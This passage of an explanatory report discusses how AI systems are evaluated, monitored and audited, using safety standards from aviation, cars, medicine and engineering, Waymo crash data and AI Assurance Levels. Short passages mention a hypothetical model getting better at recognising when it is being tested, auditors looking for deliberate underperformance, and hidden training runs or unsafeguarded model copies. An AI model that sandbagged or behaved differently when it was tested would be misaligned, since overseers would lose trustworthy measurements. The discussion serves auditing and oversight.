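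The field test still differed from real use, because NIST told the testers to imagine planning a trip or a meal, and nobody had to take the trip or eat the meal. In an earlier document, NIST called these "pseudo-real world conditions". Someone who really had a nut allergy might question the application more closely, or might trust it and end up in hospital. In September 2026 NIST published a planning manual for other organisations that want to run similar evaluations.

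Schwartz and Waters, who both worked on the plan for ARIA, propose a larger programme called FRAME, based at Virginia State University. Thousands of remote participants would do realistic tasks with commercial AI systems, while scripted chatbot sessions would run through the same scenarios. The logs would record whether participants used the system's answers, overrode them or gave up. People and a language model would each label both sets of sessions by the same rules.

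Using the same scenarios would make the evaluation gap easier to explain. Suppose Wren finds the right route for 95% of delayed parcels in the scripted sessions, but participants using Wren end up with the right route for only 80%. The 15-point difference would come mainly from how people phrase their requests and what they do with the answers. With both results, rather than only the benchmark's 95%, a delivery company could decide which steps to automate and which to leave to a dispatcher.

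Schwartz and Waters compare benchmarks to laboratory results, and pilots and incident reports to medical case reports. They think AI evaluation lacks an equivalent of epidemiology, which would follow the effects of a system across many organisations over a long time. FRAME would only partly fill this gap, because its participants would work in a test environment, on safe substitutes for high-stakes tasks. Sponsors would also help design the scenarios, and a sponsor with a product to sell might prefer easy ones. The programme is still a plan, so nobody knows yet how well its results would predict what happens in real workplaces.

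### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have produced some of the best evidence from use, because companies record every mile and crash statistics already exist for comparison. But deaths are so rare that comparing death rates takes an enormous amount of driving. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND started from the American figures for 2013, when 32,719 people died in nearly three trillion miles of driving, or about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

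Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, at 77 per 100 million miles, so fewer than four million miles without an injury would support the same conclusion about injuries. A company can learn much sooner from common, less serious outcomes if they tend to rise and fall with the rare, serious ones.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. In September 2026 it announced that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, a difference of 841 crashes (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). These figures imply that its cars were in about 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,026 expected for human drivers. With that many crashes, chance could move the 82% figure by only about three percentage points either way.

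The comparison with human drivers is a bigger source of uncertainty. If a fleet never drives on ice, its record will look too good compared with that of people who do. Lin and colleagues cite a checklist under which such studies should match the places, road types and driving conditions. Waymo also did this analysis itself.

An independent study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Because the study is independent, it probably strengthens the general conclusion more than another 50 million miles in Waymo's own analysis would.

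Both averages combine widely varying results. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception. In earlier Waymo data, the company's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 44% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes. Front-to-rear collisions made up about half of the remaining injury crashes.

In November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, concluding that the freeway service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame and that another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol vehicle holding back traffic. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions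 and corrective measures.

Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, its second halt of the year, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Freeway rides had been available in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

The DMV's decision is compatible with an 82% reduction in injury crashes. Suppose human drivers have 3.8 injury crashes per million miles and a driverless fleet has 0.65 outside roadworks, a reduction of about 83%. Suppose also that roadworks make up 0.1% of the fleet's miles and that its rate there is 38, ten times the human rate. Its overall rate is then 0.999 × 0.65 + 0.001 × 38, or about 0.69, still an 82% reduction. A serious danger to road workers would therefore lower the overall reduction by only about one percentage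 point.

The average might not change if a car drives into a construction closure and nobody is hurt, because an analysis of injury crashes counts the incident as zero. The DMV didn't need a crash rate to see the danger of cars driving towards people at work, and the repeat after May was good evidence that the earlier corrections hadn't solved the problem. The DMV restricted the freeway service and left the cars on city streets. This fits the evidence, because the crash data are a good reason to let the cars operate but the incidents justify keeping them off certain roads until Waymo fixes the fault.

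### Loosening supervision in stages

Regulators can also require close supervision at first and relax it as evidence builds. Suppose a state lets an AI prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of creams and other topical products. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. From then on, the physician checks a weekly sample.

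Checking the first 100 patients can reveal a bad system, but finding no serious mistakes among them doesn't establish that the system is good. If the AI makes a serious mistake with 1% of patients, there is a 37% chance that the first 100 include no such case, and a less than 1% chance that the first 500 include none. Even after 500 patients without a serious mistake, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of such mistakes would be about 0.6%. That rate may be acceptable for acne creams, but it would be far too high for a drug that can kill.

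Reaching a certain number of patients also justifies less review only if the physician has found few mistakes in their cases. Once she reviews only a sample, she will take longer to notice problems. If one prescription in 200 is wrong and she checks 20 a week, she will find a mistake about once every ten weeks.

A physician's review measures whether the AI prescribes as a doctor would. Someone has to follow patients up to find out whether their skin improves or reacts badly. Comparing them with patients who saw a doctor would show which approach works better. Planned follow-up is unusual for medical AI. Williams and Scurrell cite a finding that only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for surveillance after release.

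Relaxing supervision in stages suits acne treatment because mistakes are usually visible and reversible, and patients have no reason to hide them. It would work badly for Wren's malware filters because attackers could send harmless requests while staff were reading everything, then send malicious ones once staff were reading less.

### Reusing a release benchmark for monitoring

For monitoring, Wren's company can reuse the release benchmark's definition of a failure, its marking rules and a core of its secret questions to keep results comparable. It should also keep the old grader. If a new grader gives surprising results, staff can mark the same answers with both.

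Before release, testers switched off Wren's filters and used the strongest prompts they could find, to find out the most that Wren could do. For monitoring, they need to test the product that customers use, with its filters, standing instructions and web search. They should send the questions through ordinary customer accounts where possible, so that neither Wren nor the company's staff treat them differently. To find out whether an update has made Wren more dangerous without its filters, the company has to repeat the pre-release test separately.

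The mix of questions should change too. If half the release benchmark is about Python and most customers use Wren to answer complaints, the overall score is a poor measure of their experience. The company can weight each type of question by its share of real use and add new questions based on incidents. After May, for example, it would have been sensible to add a question about roadworks to any driving test.

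Each time the company revises the test, it should run the old and new versions on the same version of Wren. Suppose Wren scores 88% on the old test and 83% on the new one. Three months later, it scores 82% on the new test, so it has declined by about one point. If the company hadn't run both tests at the time of the revision, it might compare 82% with 88% and think Wren had declined by six points.

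The pass mark used for release isn't enough for monitoring, because Wren could get steadily worse for months and still pass. The company also needs an alarm for declines from Wren's usual score, and it needs to decide in advance how staff will respond. Participants in NIST's workshops asked for baselines and thresholds of this kind.

The company can also use the monitoring results to check the release benchmark. If the benchmark predicted failures in 1% of customer-service conversations and 3% of a graded sample of real ones fail, the company has measured its evaluation gap for that use. It can then use the failures the benchmark missed to write better questions before the next release. It can't just triple the next prediction, because a new version of Wren may fail in different ways, and because the fixed prompts in ARIA understated the risk of some applications and overstated the risk of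 another.

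## Graded test standards in aviation, cars, medicine and engineering models

Engineers in older safety-critical fields usually grade a test by what people will do with the result, rather than calling it good or bad in general. Some grades describe a tool, such as a program that checks aircraft code. Others describe the evidence behind a prediction, such as the tests of a simulated lung, or a finished system, such as a car's brakes. In AI evaluation, a benchmark is a tool, its score is evidence and Wren is the system.

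*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) explains why one kind of approval can't replace another. An engineering program with fixed settings may give the same output every time and still be wrong. Its developers may have tested it well without completing qualification, the formal approval process. Even a qualified program can run a model that doesn't suit the job.

### Software tools for aircraft

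Aircraft developers follow an industry standard called DO-178C, which sorts software into five levels by the worst result of a failure. A failure of Level A software could contribute to a catastrophe, usually the loss of the aircraft. A failure at Level D has minor effects, and one at Level E has none. Developers must meet 71 objectives for Level A and 26 for Level D.

A companion standard, DO-330, covers the tools developers use to write and check this software. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts both standards in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). Developers may show compliance another way, but those who choose this one must follow it in full.

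A tool needs qualification only if its output counts towards approval and nobody checks that output separately. The required tool qualification level, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5, depends on the level of the aircraft software and on what an error in the tool could do.

| What an error in the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error, because the tool's output becomes part of the aircraft software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
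| Miss an error, when developers also use the tool's results to justify skipping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, when developers rely on the tool only for the check it automates | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, describes a program that checks whether source code follows a company's coding rules. If the developers use it only for that, TQL-5 is enough even for Level A software. If they also use a clean result to justify skipping other checks, the program needs TQL-4 for Levels A and B. Pothon explains that the requirement is stricter because aviation relies on several layers of checking to catch errors, and the developers are removing one.

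At TQL-4, the tool's documents must describe everything the tool does, and someone must verify that it works as described. Developers who can't get those documents may still use the tool at TQL-5, but they can claim credit only for the check it performs.

### Tool confidence levels for cars

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, rates each tool in two ways. Tool impact is TI1 if a fault in the tool could neither introduce an error into a safety-related part of the car nor hide one, and TI2 if it could do either. Tool error detection rates how likely the company is to prevent or catch a wrong output. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials Ensuring Confidence in Your Software Tools* gives the grades as TD1 for high confidence, TD2 for medium and TD3 for all other cases.

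The ratings together determine the tool confidence level (TCL). A tool with TI1 or TD1 gets TCL1 and needs no qualification. A TI2 tool gets TCL2 if its detection rating is TD2 and TCL3 if it is TD3, and both levels require qualification. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification*, most tools are TI2, and the TCL depends on how a project uses the tool. A carmaker can therefore move a tool from TCL3 to TCL1 by adding a reliable check on its output, without changing the tool.

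itemis' *Tool qualification* lists four ways companies can qualify a tool: pointing to its record of past use, evaluating how its makers developed it, validating it directly, and choosing one whose makers followed a safety standard. The best choice depends partly on how dangerous the car's system is. ISO 26262 grades that danger separately, from ASIL A to ASIL D, by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. This rating then sets how rigorous and independent the safety work must be, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026).

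For a TCL3 tool at ASIL A and B, ISO 26262 favours qualification through past use and a review of the development process. At ASIL C and D, it favours direct validation or development under a safety standard. Researchers trust many AI benchmarks mainly because other researchers already use and trust them. By the car industry's logic, past use is good support for a benchmark when a mistake would be minor, but weak support when it would be dangerous.

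### Grading a benchmark as a tool

Suppose Lockpick is a benchmark of 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, scored by how often a model gives working help. A researcher uses it to compare two ways of training Wren to refuse. If Lockpick's scores are misleading, the worse method could end up in the product, so Lockpick's tool impact is TI2. But Wren will go through red-teaming and other tests before release, which will probably expose a serious weakness, so detection is TD1 and the confidence level is TCL1. Under DO-330, Lockpick would need no qualification, because nobody is using its result to get Wren approved.

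Now suppose the executives decide to release Wren if it passes Lockpick, and cancel the red-teaming and the human uplift study to save time. Lockpick still can't insert a fault into Wren, but it can miss one, and nothing else will catch it. Its detection rating falls to TD3 and its confidence level to TCL3. Under DO-330 it belongs in the middle row of the table, because a pass now justifies skipping other work. If the executives treat a major cyberattack as equivalent to a Level A failure, Lockpick needs TQL-4. Even that may be too lenient, because aircraft software still goes through other checks when a tool replaces one of them, and Lockpick is now the only check on Wren.

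At this level the company should validate Lockpick directly, for example by running it on models known to help attackers. If engineers build 20 such models and Lockpick catches all of them, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. This limit assumes the 20 models are typical of the dangerous models Lockpick will be used on, which is hard to ensure.

Bringing back the uplift study may be cheaper than perfecting Lockpick. If Lockpick misses 10% of dangerous models, the study misses 20%, and their errors are independent, only 2% of dangerous models will be missed by both. But if both tests record Wren's answers with the same faulty software, the figure could be much closer to 10%.

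If the company used Lockpick's scores as a reward in training, marking errors would shape Wren itself, much as a faulty code generator puts errors into aircraft software. By the logic of DO-330, that use would call for TQL-1, the strictest qualification level, even though the researcher used the same 1,000 questions without any qualification.

### Evidence from a simulated patient

ASME V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, covers evidence from computer models of medical devices. Developers rate how much a decision depends on the model compared with other evidence (model influence) and how bad a wrong decision would be (decision consequence). The two ratings are combined into a model risk, and the higher the risk, the more evidence developers need that the model is credible.

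*Validation of a Computational Respiratory System Model for Mechanical Ventilation* (Hennigs, Danielson and colleagues, 2026) applied the standard to a simulated patient on a ventilator. Some hospitals use software to wean patients off ventilators, gradually reducing support until they can breathe alone. The simulation would let developers test such software on virtual patients before trying it on real ones.

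In this hypothetical use, Hennigs and colleagues rated the model's influence as medium, because bench tests, studies in living subjects and clinical data would also inform the decision on whether the software was safe. They rated the consequence as low, because the simulation involves no patients and alarms, clinicians and later tests would stop a wrong decision from harming anyone. Together, the two ratings gave a medium-low model risk.

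The researchers accepted a prediction if it fell within the 90% confidence interval of the comparison data or if its average error was at most 10%. Where neither criterion applied, they accepted a well-reasoned justification. The model passed five validation tests against published data. They also fitted the model to recordings from four ventilated patients and fixed its settings. It then predicted a later stretch of each patient's recordings well.

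According to the paper, a structured code review, formal tests of every component and checks on the size of the numerical errors had not been completed. Once they are, all the validation results will need to be re-evaluated before anyone uses the model in a regulatory submission.

The medium-low rating is reasonable for early testing, but the later tests lower it twice, once by reducing the influence and again by reducing the consequence. The 90% criterion is also easier to meet with fewer comparison measurements, because the interval is wider.

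The rating would change with the use. The lower two rows here are invented.

| Use of the same simulation | Influence | Consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source of evidence in preclinical testing | Medium | Low | Medium-low |
| The only evidence for starting a closely supervised trial in patients | High | Medium | Medium-high |
| The only evidence for letting the software run without supervision | High | High | High |

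Recordings from four patients may be acceptable for the use in the top row. For the use in the bottom row, a hospital would want fully verified code, a test by an outside group, and data from many more patients with different diseases. But V&V 40 doesn't specify how many patients a "high" risk requires. Developers set their own goals and defend them, as companies do under the EU's Code of Practice.

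### Putting a price on a wrong answer

Engineers can sometimes replace words such as "medium" with money. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, define a model's risk as the average cost of using its output:

R = Σ P(s) × P(o | s) × C(s, o).

Here, s is the true state of the thing examined, o is the model's output, and C is the cost of acting on that output in that state. If nobody uses the output, the model's only risk is the cost of building it.

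The researchers' example is an image classifier that looks for damage in X-ray images of welds. Human inspection costs £350 per image. In a test, the classifier missed two of 64 cracked welds. Allowing for the small sample, the researchers estimate a miss rate of about 4.4%. Under their assumptions, a missed crack costs about £48,750 on average, so misses add roughly £2,150 to the expected cost of each cracked weld.

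They considered a plan in which an inspector sees only the images that the classifier flags as serious damage. If all the defects are cracks, this plan beats inspecting everything by hand only when more than 87.2% of the welds are sound. A classifier with the same error rates could therefore suit a careful builder but not a careless one. The calculation assumes that inspectors never make mistakes, which favours inspecting by hand.

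### The FDA's draft guidance on AI models

In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed using influence and consequence to judge AI models in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). The guidance covers AI that produces evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. A company would go through seven steps:

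1. Define the question.
2. Define the model's context of use.
3. Assess the model's risk.
4. Plan how to establish its credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

The FDA says the proposal draws on experience with more than 500 submissions since 2016 that included AI components. But the proposal is still a draft, and its recommendations are non-binding. In June 2026 the agency's website marked it "Not for implementation", and Yang (2026), in *Digital Twins for Clinical Development*, still listed it as a draft in November. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that the departures of the FDA's commissioner and its chief AI officer had left the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain.

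*Regulatory Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence Models to Reduce Sample Sizes* (Smith, Fakhouri and colleagues, 2026) applies the steps to a model that predicts how each patient in a trial would do without the drug. Three of the four authors work for Unlearn.AI, which develops such models. The fourth, Tala Fakhouri, was a contact for the FDA's draft.

Statisticians can use the predictions to adjust for some of the natural variation between patients, so the trial needs fewer patients. According to Yang, if the predictions have a correlation of ρ with the actual outcomes, the variance falls to roughly 1 − ρ² times its original value. A trial that needed 600 patients would then need about 450 if ρ is 0.5. But if ρ turns out to be 0.3, the trial would need 546. With only 450, its chance of detecting a real benefit would fall from the planned 90% to about 84%.

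Smith and colleagues rate the consequence as low because a trial that is too small may miss an effective drug but is still valid. They describe the reduced statistical power as the company's risk, but patients would also lose out if an effective drug failed its trial. The model's influence ranges from low to high, depending on how many patients the company cuts from the trial.

Yang compares this with using a similar model to replace the untreated group. If the model predicts that untreated patients will lose six points on a memory test, but they would actually lose four, a useless drug will appear to save two points. Researchers couldn't detect the error from the trial because it has no untreated patients. Yang places this use at the high end of both influence and consequence when it supports a regulatory conclusion.

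### NASA's credibility levels

NASA wrote its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. During the flight, engineers used a program called Crater to estimate the damage from a piece of foam hundreds of times larger than the debris in the program's test data. Crater predicted deep damage, but the engineers discounted the result because they believed the program overestimated damage, though nobody had evidence of how it performed on a piece that large.

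The 2008 version of the standard grades a model's results from 0 to 4 on eight factors, including verification, validation, the quality of the input data and the history of use. For validation, Level 1 means the model's concepts and equations agree with simple references, and Level 4 means its results agree with data from the real system. Each project decides what level is high enough for its decision.

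The overall score in that version is the lowest of the eight factor scores. A benchmark that scored 4 on seven factors and 1 on validation would average about 3.6, but its overall score would be 1. BetterBench averages its scores, so good documentation can make up for a serious weakness. NASA's rule is harsh, but it suits a release decision better, because documentation doesn't help if the test measures the wrong ability.

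### Research-use-only laboratory tests

Medical laboratories separate research from decisions about patients. Under FDA rules, a test product still in the research phase carries the label "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures." The manufacturer doesn't have to show the FDA that the product can diagnose anything.

Under a US law known as CLIA, a laboratory that designs its own test must establish the test's accuracy, precision, sensitivity and specificity, the range of values it can report and what counts as normal before using it to report results for patient care. Research laboratories are exempt if they don't report results for individual patients' care. Both kinds of laboratory can use much the same equipment. Illumina, for instance, has sold versions of one DNA sequencer as the MiSeq for research and the MiSeqDx for diagnosis.

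Benchmark developers could adopt a similar label with almost no effort. A "research use only" benchmark could stay public and experimental, but a company that wanted to base a release on it would have to validate it for that purpose. The label alone wouldn't stop misuse. Clinical laboratories have built their own diagnostic tests from research-only products, and in March 2025 a federal court struck down an FDA rule that would have regulated laboratories' in-house tests as medical devices.

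### Integrity levels for systems

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels (SILs) to grade how reliably a system performs a particular safety function, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. Engineers use the chance of failure per demand if the function is needed no more than once a year, and the rate of dangerous failures per hour if it is needed more often or all the time. AI Assurance Levels have a similar name, but they grade an assessment of a system.

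| Level | Chance of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---:|---:|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the pressure in a tank gets dangerously high once every 20 years, and the owner can accept an explosion no more than once every 10,000 years. The valve may then fail on at most 20 of every 10,000 demands, or 0.2%, which falls within SIL 2. By the rule of three, about 1,500 realistic trials without a failure would support that figure.

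Wren's 1,000 refusals of malware requests gave an upper limit of 0.3% on its failure rate, which also falls within SIL 2 on the per-demand scale, but that scale is for rare demands. If attackers send Wren 100 such requests an hour, a 0.3% failure rate means 0.3 failures an hour, about 30,000 times the highest rate allowed for SIL 1. A company that advertised its filters as "SIL 2" based on this test would be using the wrong scale.

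Grading a system correctly also depends on correctly judging the consequences of a failure. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS, a flight-control function on the 737 MAX, as "major" in normal flight, which is two steps below catastrophic. The function relied on a single sensor at a time. False sensor readings activated it on two aircraft, which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The software had met its specification, so more testing against that specification would not have prevented the crashes.

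### Why testing can't prove extreme reliability

Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to be "extremely improbable", which usually means no more than one in a billion flight hours. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) treats aviation as a model for AI regulation and as proof that highly complex systems can have verifiable, quantitative safety thresholds. Such thresholds are possible for many physical parts, but much less so for software. Under DO-178C, a software level doesn't imply any particular failure rate. Under IEC 61508, engineers likewise calculate failure rates for hardware that breaks at random, but for software the standard recommends stricter design and testing methods at higher levels.

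Two papers from 1993 explain why. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed that direct testing would take too long. To support a rate below one failure in a billion hours with 95% confidence, testers need about three billion hours without a failure. A thousand copies running day and night would take about 340 years to accumulate those hours. Driverless-car companies have the same problem with deaths per mile, but the death rate they have to show they stay below is much higher.

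Separate teams can instead write several versions of the program so that the versions can check one another, but the benefit depends on how independently the versions fail. If each of two versions fails on one input in 100,000 and the failures are independent, both will fail on one input in 10 billion. If just 1% of each version's failures are shared, both will fail on one input in 10 million, a thousand times as often. Butler and Finelli argued that establishing the necessary independence would take an impractical amount of testing. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million test cases on 27 versions of one program and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. An AI company that uses one language model to check another faces the same difficulty, especially if both were trained on similar text.

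Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose an engineer starts with no particular belief about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for t hours without failing. Under a standard way of representing that ignorance, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is

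t/(t + s).

After 10,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 10,000 without one, and only a 10% chance of running another 90,000. To be much more confident, the engineer needs strong evidence from other sources. Littlewood and Strigini considered experience with earlier products, good development practices, redundancy and mathematical proof. All of these can help, but Littlewood and Strigini found no way to show that they lower the failure rate to one in a billion hours.

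Their argument applies only to extreme claims. An AI company can test whether a customer-service agent fails in fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations, but testing alone can't show that a model will cause a disaster less than once in a billion uses.

### How far the analogy goes for general-purpose AI

The tool standards carry over best to AI evaluation because a company can use them without knowing Wren's failure rate. Before running any tests, it can work out whether a mistake in Lockpick would reach customers and who would catch it.

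Context of use is harder to carry over to Wren. Hennigs and colleagues could write down four questions about one kind of ventilator software for adult patients. Wren's customers use it for tax advice, poetry, medical questions and software, and will keep finding new uses. Public release is a context of use, but no benchmark covers it. The company can make narrower claims, for example that Wren can't help a novice attack a power network, and grade the evidence for each one separately, but it will still miss dangers that nobody thought to list. A hospital that uses Wren only to summarise discharge letters could follow V&V 40 almost as written.

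AI systems also change faster than these standards allow for. Under DO-330, developers can reuse a qualified tool without further work only if its version, requirements and operating environment, among other things, are unchanged. If the tool or its environment changes, the FAA expects an impact analysis of what needs rechecking. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that uses mathematical methods to search software for bugs, describes these rules as a poor fit for a tool under active development, because every release that changes its abilities may need requalification.

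For Lockpick, a new version of Wren counts as a new environment, because the update may change how Wren formats its answers or make it better at recognising when it is being tested. A full validation after every update would be impractical, but an impact analysis might take a day. Staff could read 50 answers, rerun Lockpick on a few models with known abilities, and repeat the full validation only if something looked wrong.

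*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out that DO-330 requires the applicant to prove that the new context is equivalent to the old one. It finds no similar requirement in any AI governance instrument. The EU's Code partly fills this gap with its rules on repeat assessments, but a company that sees no reason to reassess doesn't have to prove that its old tests still work.

The biggest gap is the lack of agreed failure rates. Aviation's figure of one in a billion flight hours comes from a rough calculation. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or about one every 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them.

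Nobody has comparable numbers for general-purpose AI. Incident totals can't supply them, and experts disagree about which harms to count and how many ways a model could cause a disaster. Regulators could still start with a rough limit for one well-defined harm and revise it as evidence comes in. Aviation's figure of 100 failures per aircraft was only an assumption, but it was precise enough for engineers to design to.

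## Graded classifications proposed for AI evaluations and audits

AI evaluators have no agreed scale like the tool levels for aircraft and cars, but researchers have proposed several. Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels grade audits of AI companies. The Evidence Ladder grades the evidence that an AI system works for a particular use, and a newer set of tiers, E0 to E4, grades study designs.

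### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues published the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026. The levels are meant for companies whose general-purpose models are no more than about a year behind the best. An auditor at a higher level takes less on trust and can be more confident in the conclusion. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI models, so they have experience of the practical problems but also stand to benefit from more auditing.

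| Level | Length | Access to AI systems | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off | Already possible | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some view of the model's internals, samples of training and test logs | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
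| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full view of all models and their training data | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and hardware checks | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues describe the cost figures as loose estimates "with very high uncertainty". Automation could lower the costs, but auditors may need more computing power as the stakes rise. The forecasts for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon.

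At AAL-1, auditors examine one system, such as Wren. They run their own private tests for dangerous abilities, try to break the safeguards, read the documents the company gives them and interview a few key staff. They can find abilities that show up under standard tests and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its paperwork. They will probably miss abilities that only a very skilled tester could bring out, models the company hasn't mentioned, and anything it deliberately hides. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that Wren can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Some other professions wouldn't call such a limited exercise an audit.

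AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's tests, look inside the model for signs of deliberate underperformance, and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. They also read release checklists and records of decisions, and ask staff in several departments what happens in practice. This can expose negligence, cherry-picked test results and basic security failures, but not problems outside the samples or a sophisticated fraud. The auditors might conclude that they had reproduced the company's tests of Wren's abilities and confirmed that it followed its own release procedure.

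An AAL-3 auditor can examine any system or decision, interview anyone relevant and follow major decisions as the company makes them. Someone other than the company must fund the audit, and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports. The audit includes compute accounting, which means checking what the company's chips were doing. For example, if the company has 10,000 chips, they provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If its declared work adds up to 6.5 million, the auditors would ask about the other 700,000, which might be idle time or an undisclosed training run. Accounting for those hours could let them rule out any undisclosed run above an agreed size. They could still be fooled if someone had tampered with the monitoring equipment or if several parties were colluding.

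At AAL-4, auditors assume the company will cheat if it can. Several independently chosen teams make unannounced inspections, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, offer rewards to whistleblowers and attack their own verification system to find its weaknesses. They should be able to detect even fairly small hidden training runs and secret copies of Wren that lack safeguards. They might conclude that the company had kept to agreed limits on training for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts at evasion. A completely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography could still defeat them. Brundage and colleagues based this level partly on arms control, and think it may be needed to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

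The levels apply to whole companies because an audit of one product can be accurate and still miss dangers elsewhere in the company. Auditors might find the public version of Wren well guarded but never see an internal version with fewer filters and wider permissions. Or they might test the customer interface thoroughly while the model's weights sit on a poorly protected server, where a thief could steal them and run Wren without any filters.

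Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They suggest, for example, that a company could count as "leading" if in the past year it produced a system that was within three months of the state of the art. They don't say which level a particular decision requires.

### When audit findings lapse

Under this proposal, each finding comes with the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model. If any of these conditions changes materially, the auditor flags or downgrades the finding until someone reviews it. Findings can also have a fixed expiry date.

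Suppose an auditor finds that Wren's filters block nearly all malware requests and that a safety committee approves every release. If the company then connects Wren to web search, the finding about the committee can stand, but the finding about the filters should lapse because Wren can now fetch text that the auditor never tested. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors check slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, review releases and serious incidents when they happen, and monitor settings and model behaviour automatically.

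Deciding what counts as a material change is difficult, and there is no consensus on it. Suppose the trigger is a two-point change in Wren's score between one random set of 1,000 questions and another. If Wren's success rate is steady at 80%, chance alone will set off the trigger about a quarter of the time. A five-point trigger would avoed most false alarms, but it would miss a ten-point decline spread evenly over ten updates if the auditor compared each version only with the one before. The auditor should therefore compare every new version with the one that passed the audit.

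The company also has to report upcoming changes, and it may not want to if reporting one suspends a finding that its customers rely on. At AAL-2, auditors can partly guard against unreported changes by checking which model is in use.

### What happened in 2026

The forecast for AAL-1 was right. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's ordinary developer interface. OpenAI also provided the model's raw written reasoning, a "railfree" version of the model, and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. METR didn't assign the test an AAL, but the access was close to what AAL-1 requires.

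AAL-2 took longer than forecast. In September, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* still described third-party evaluation as mostly testing models from the outside before release. There had been some progress, though. The paper reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had answered a detailed METR questionnaire about their internal use of AI, and that their answers included information that wasn't in their public documents.

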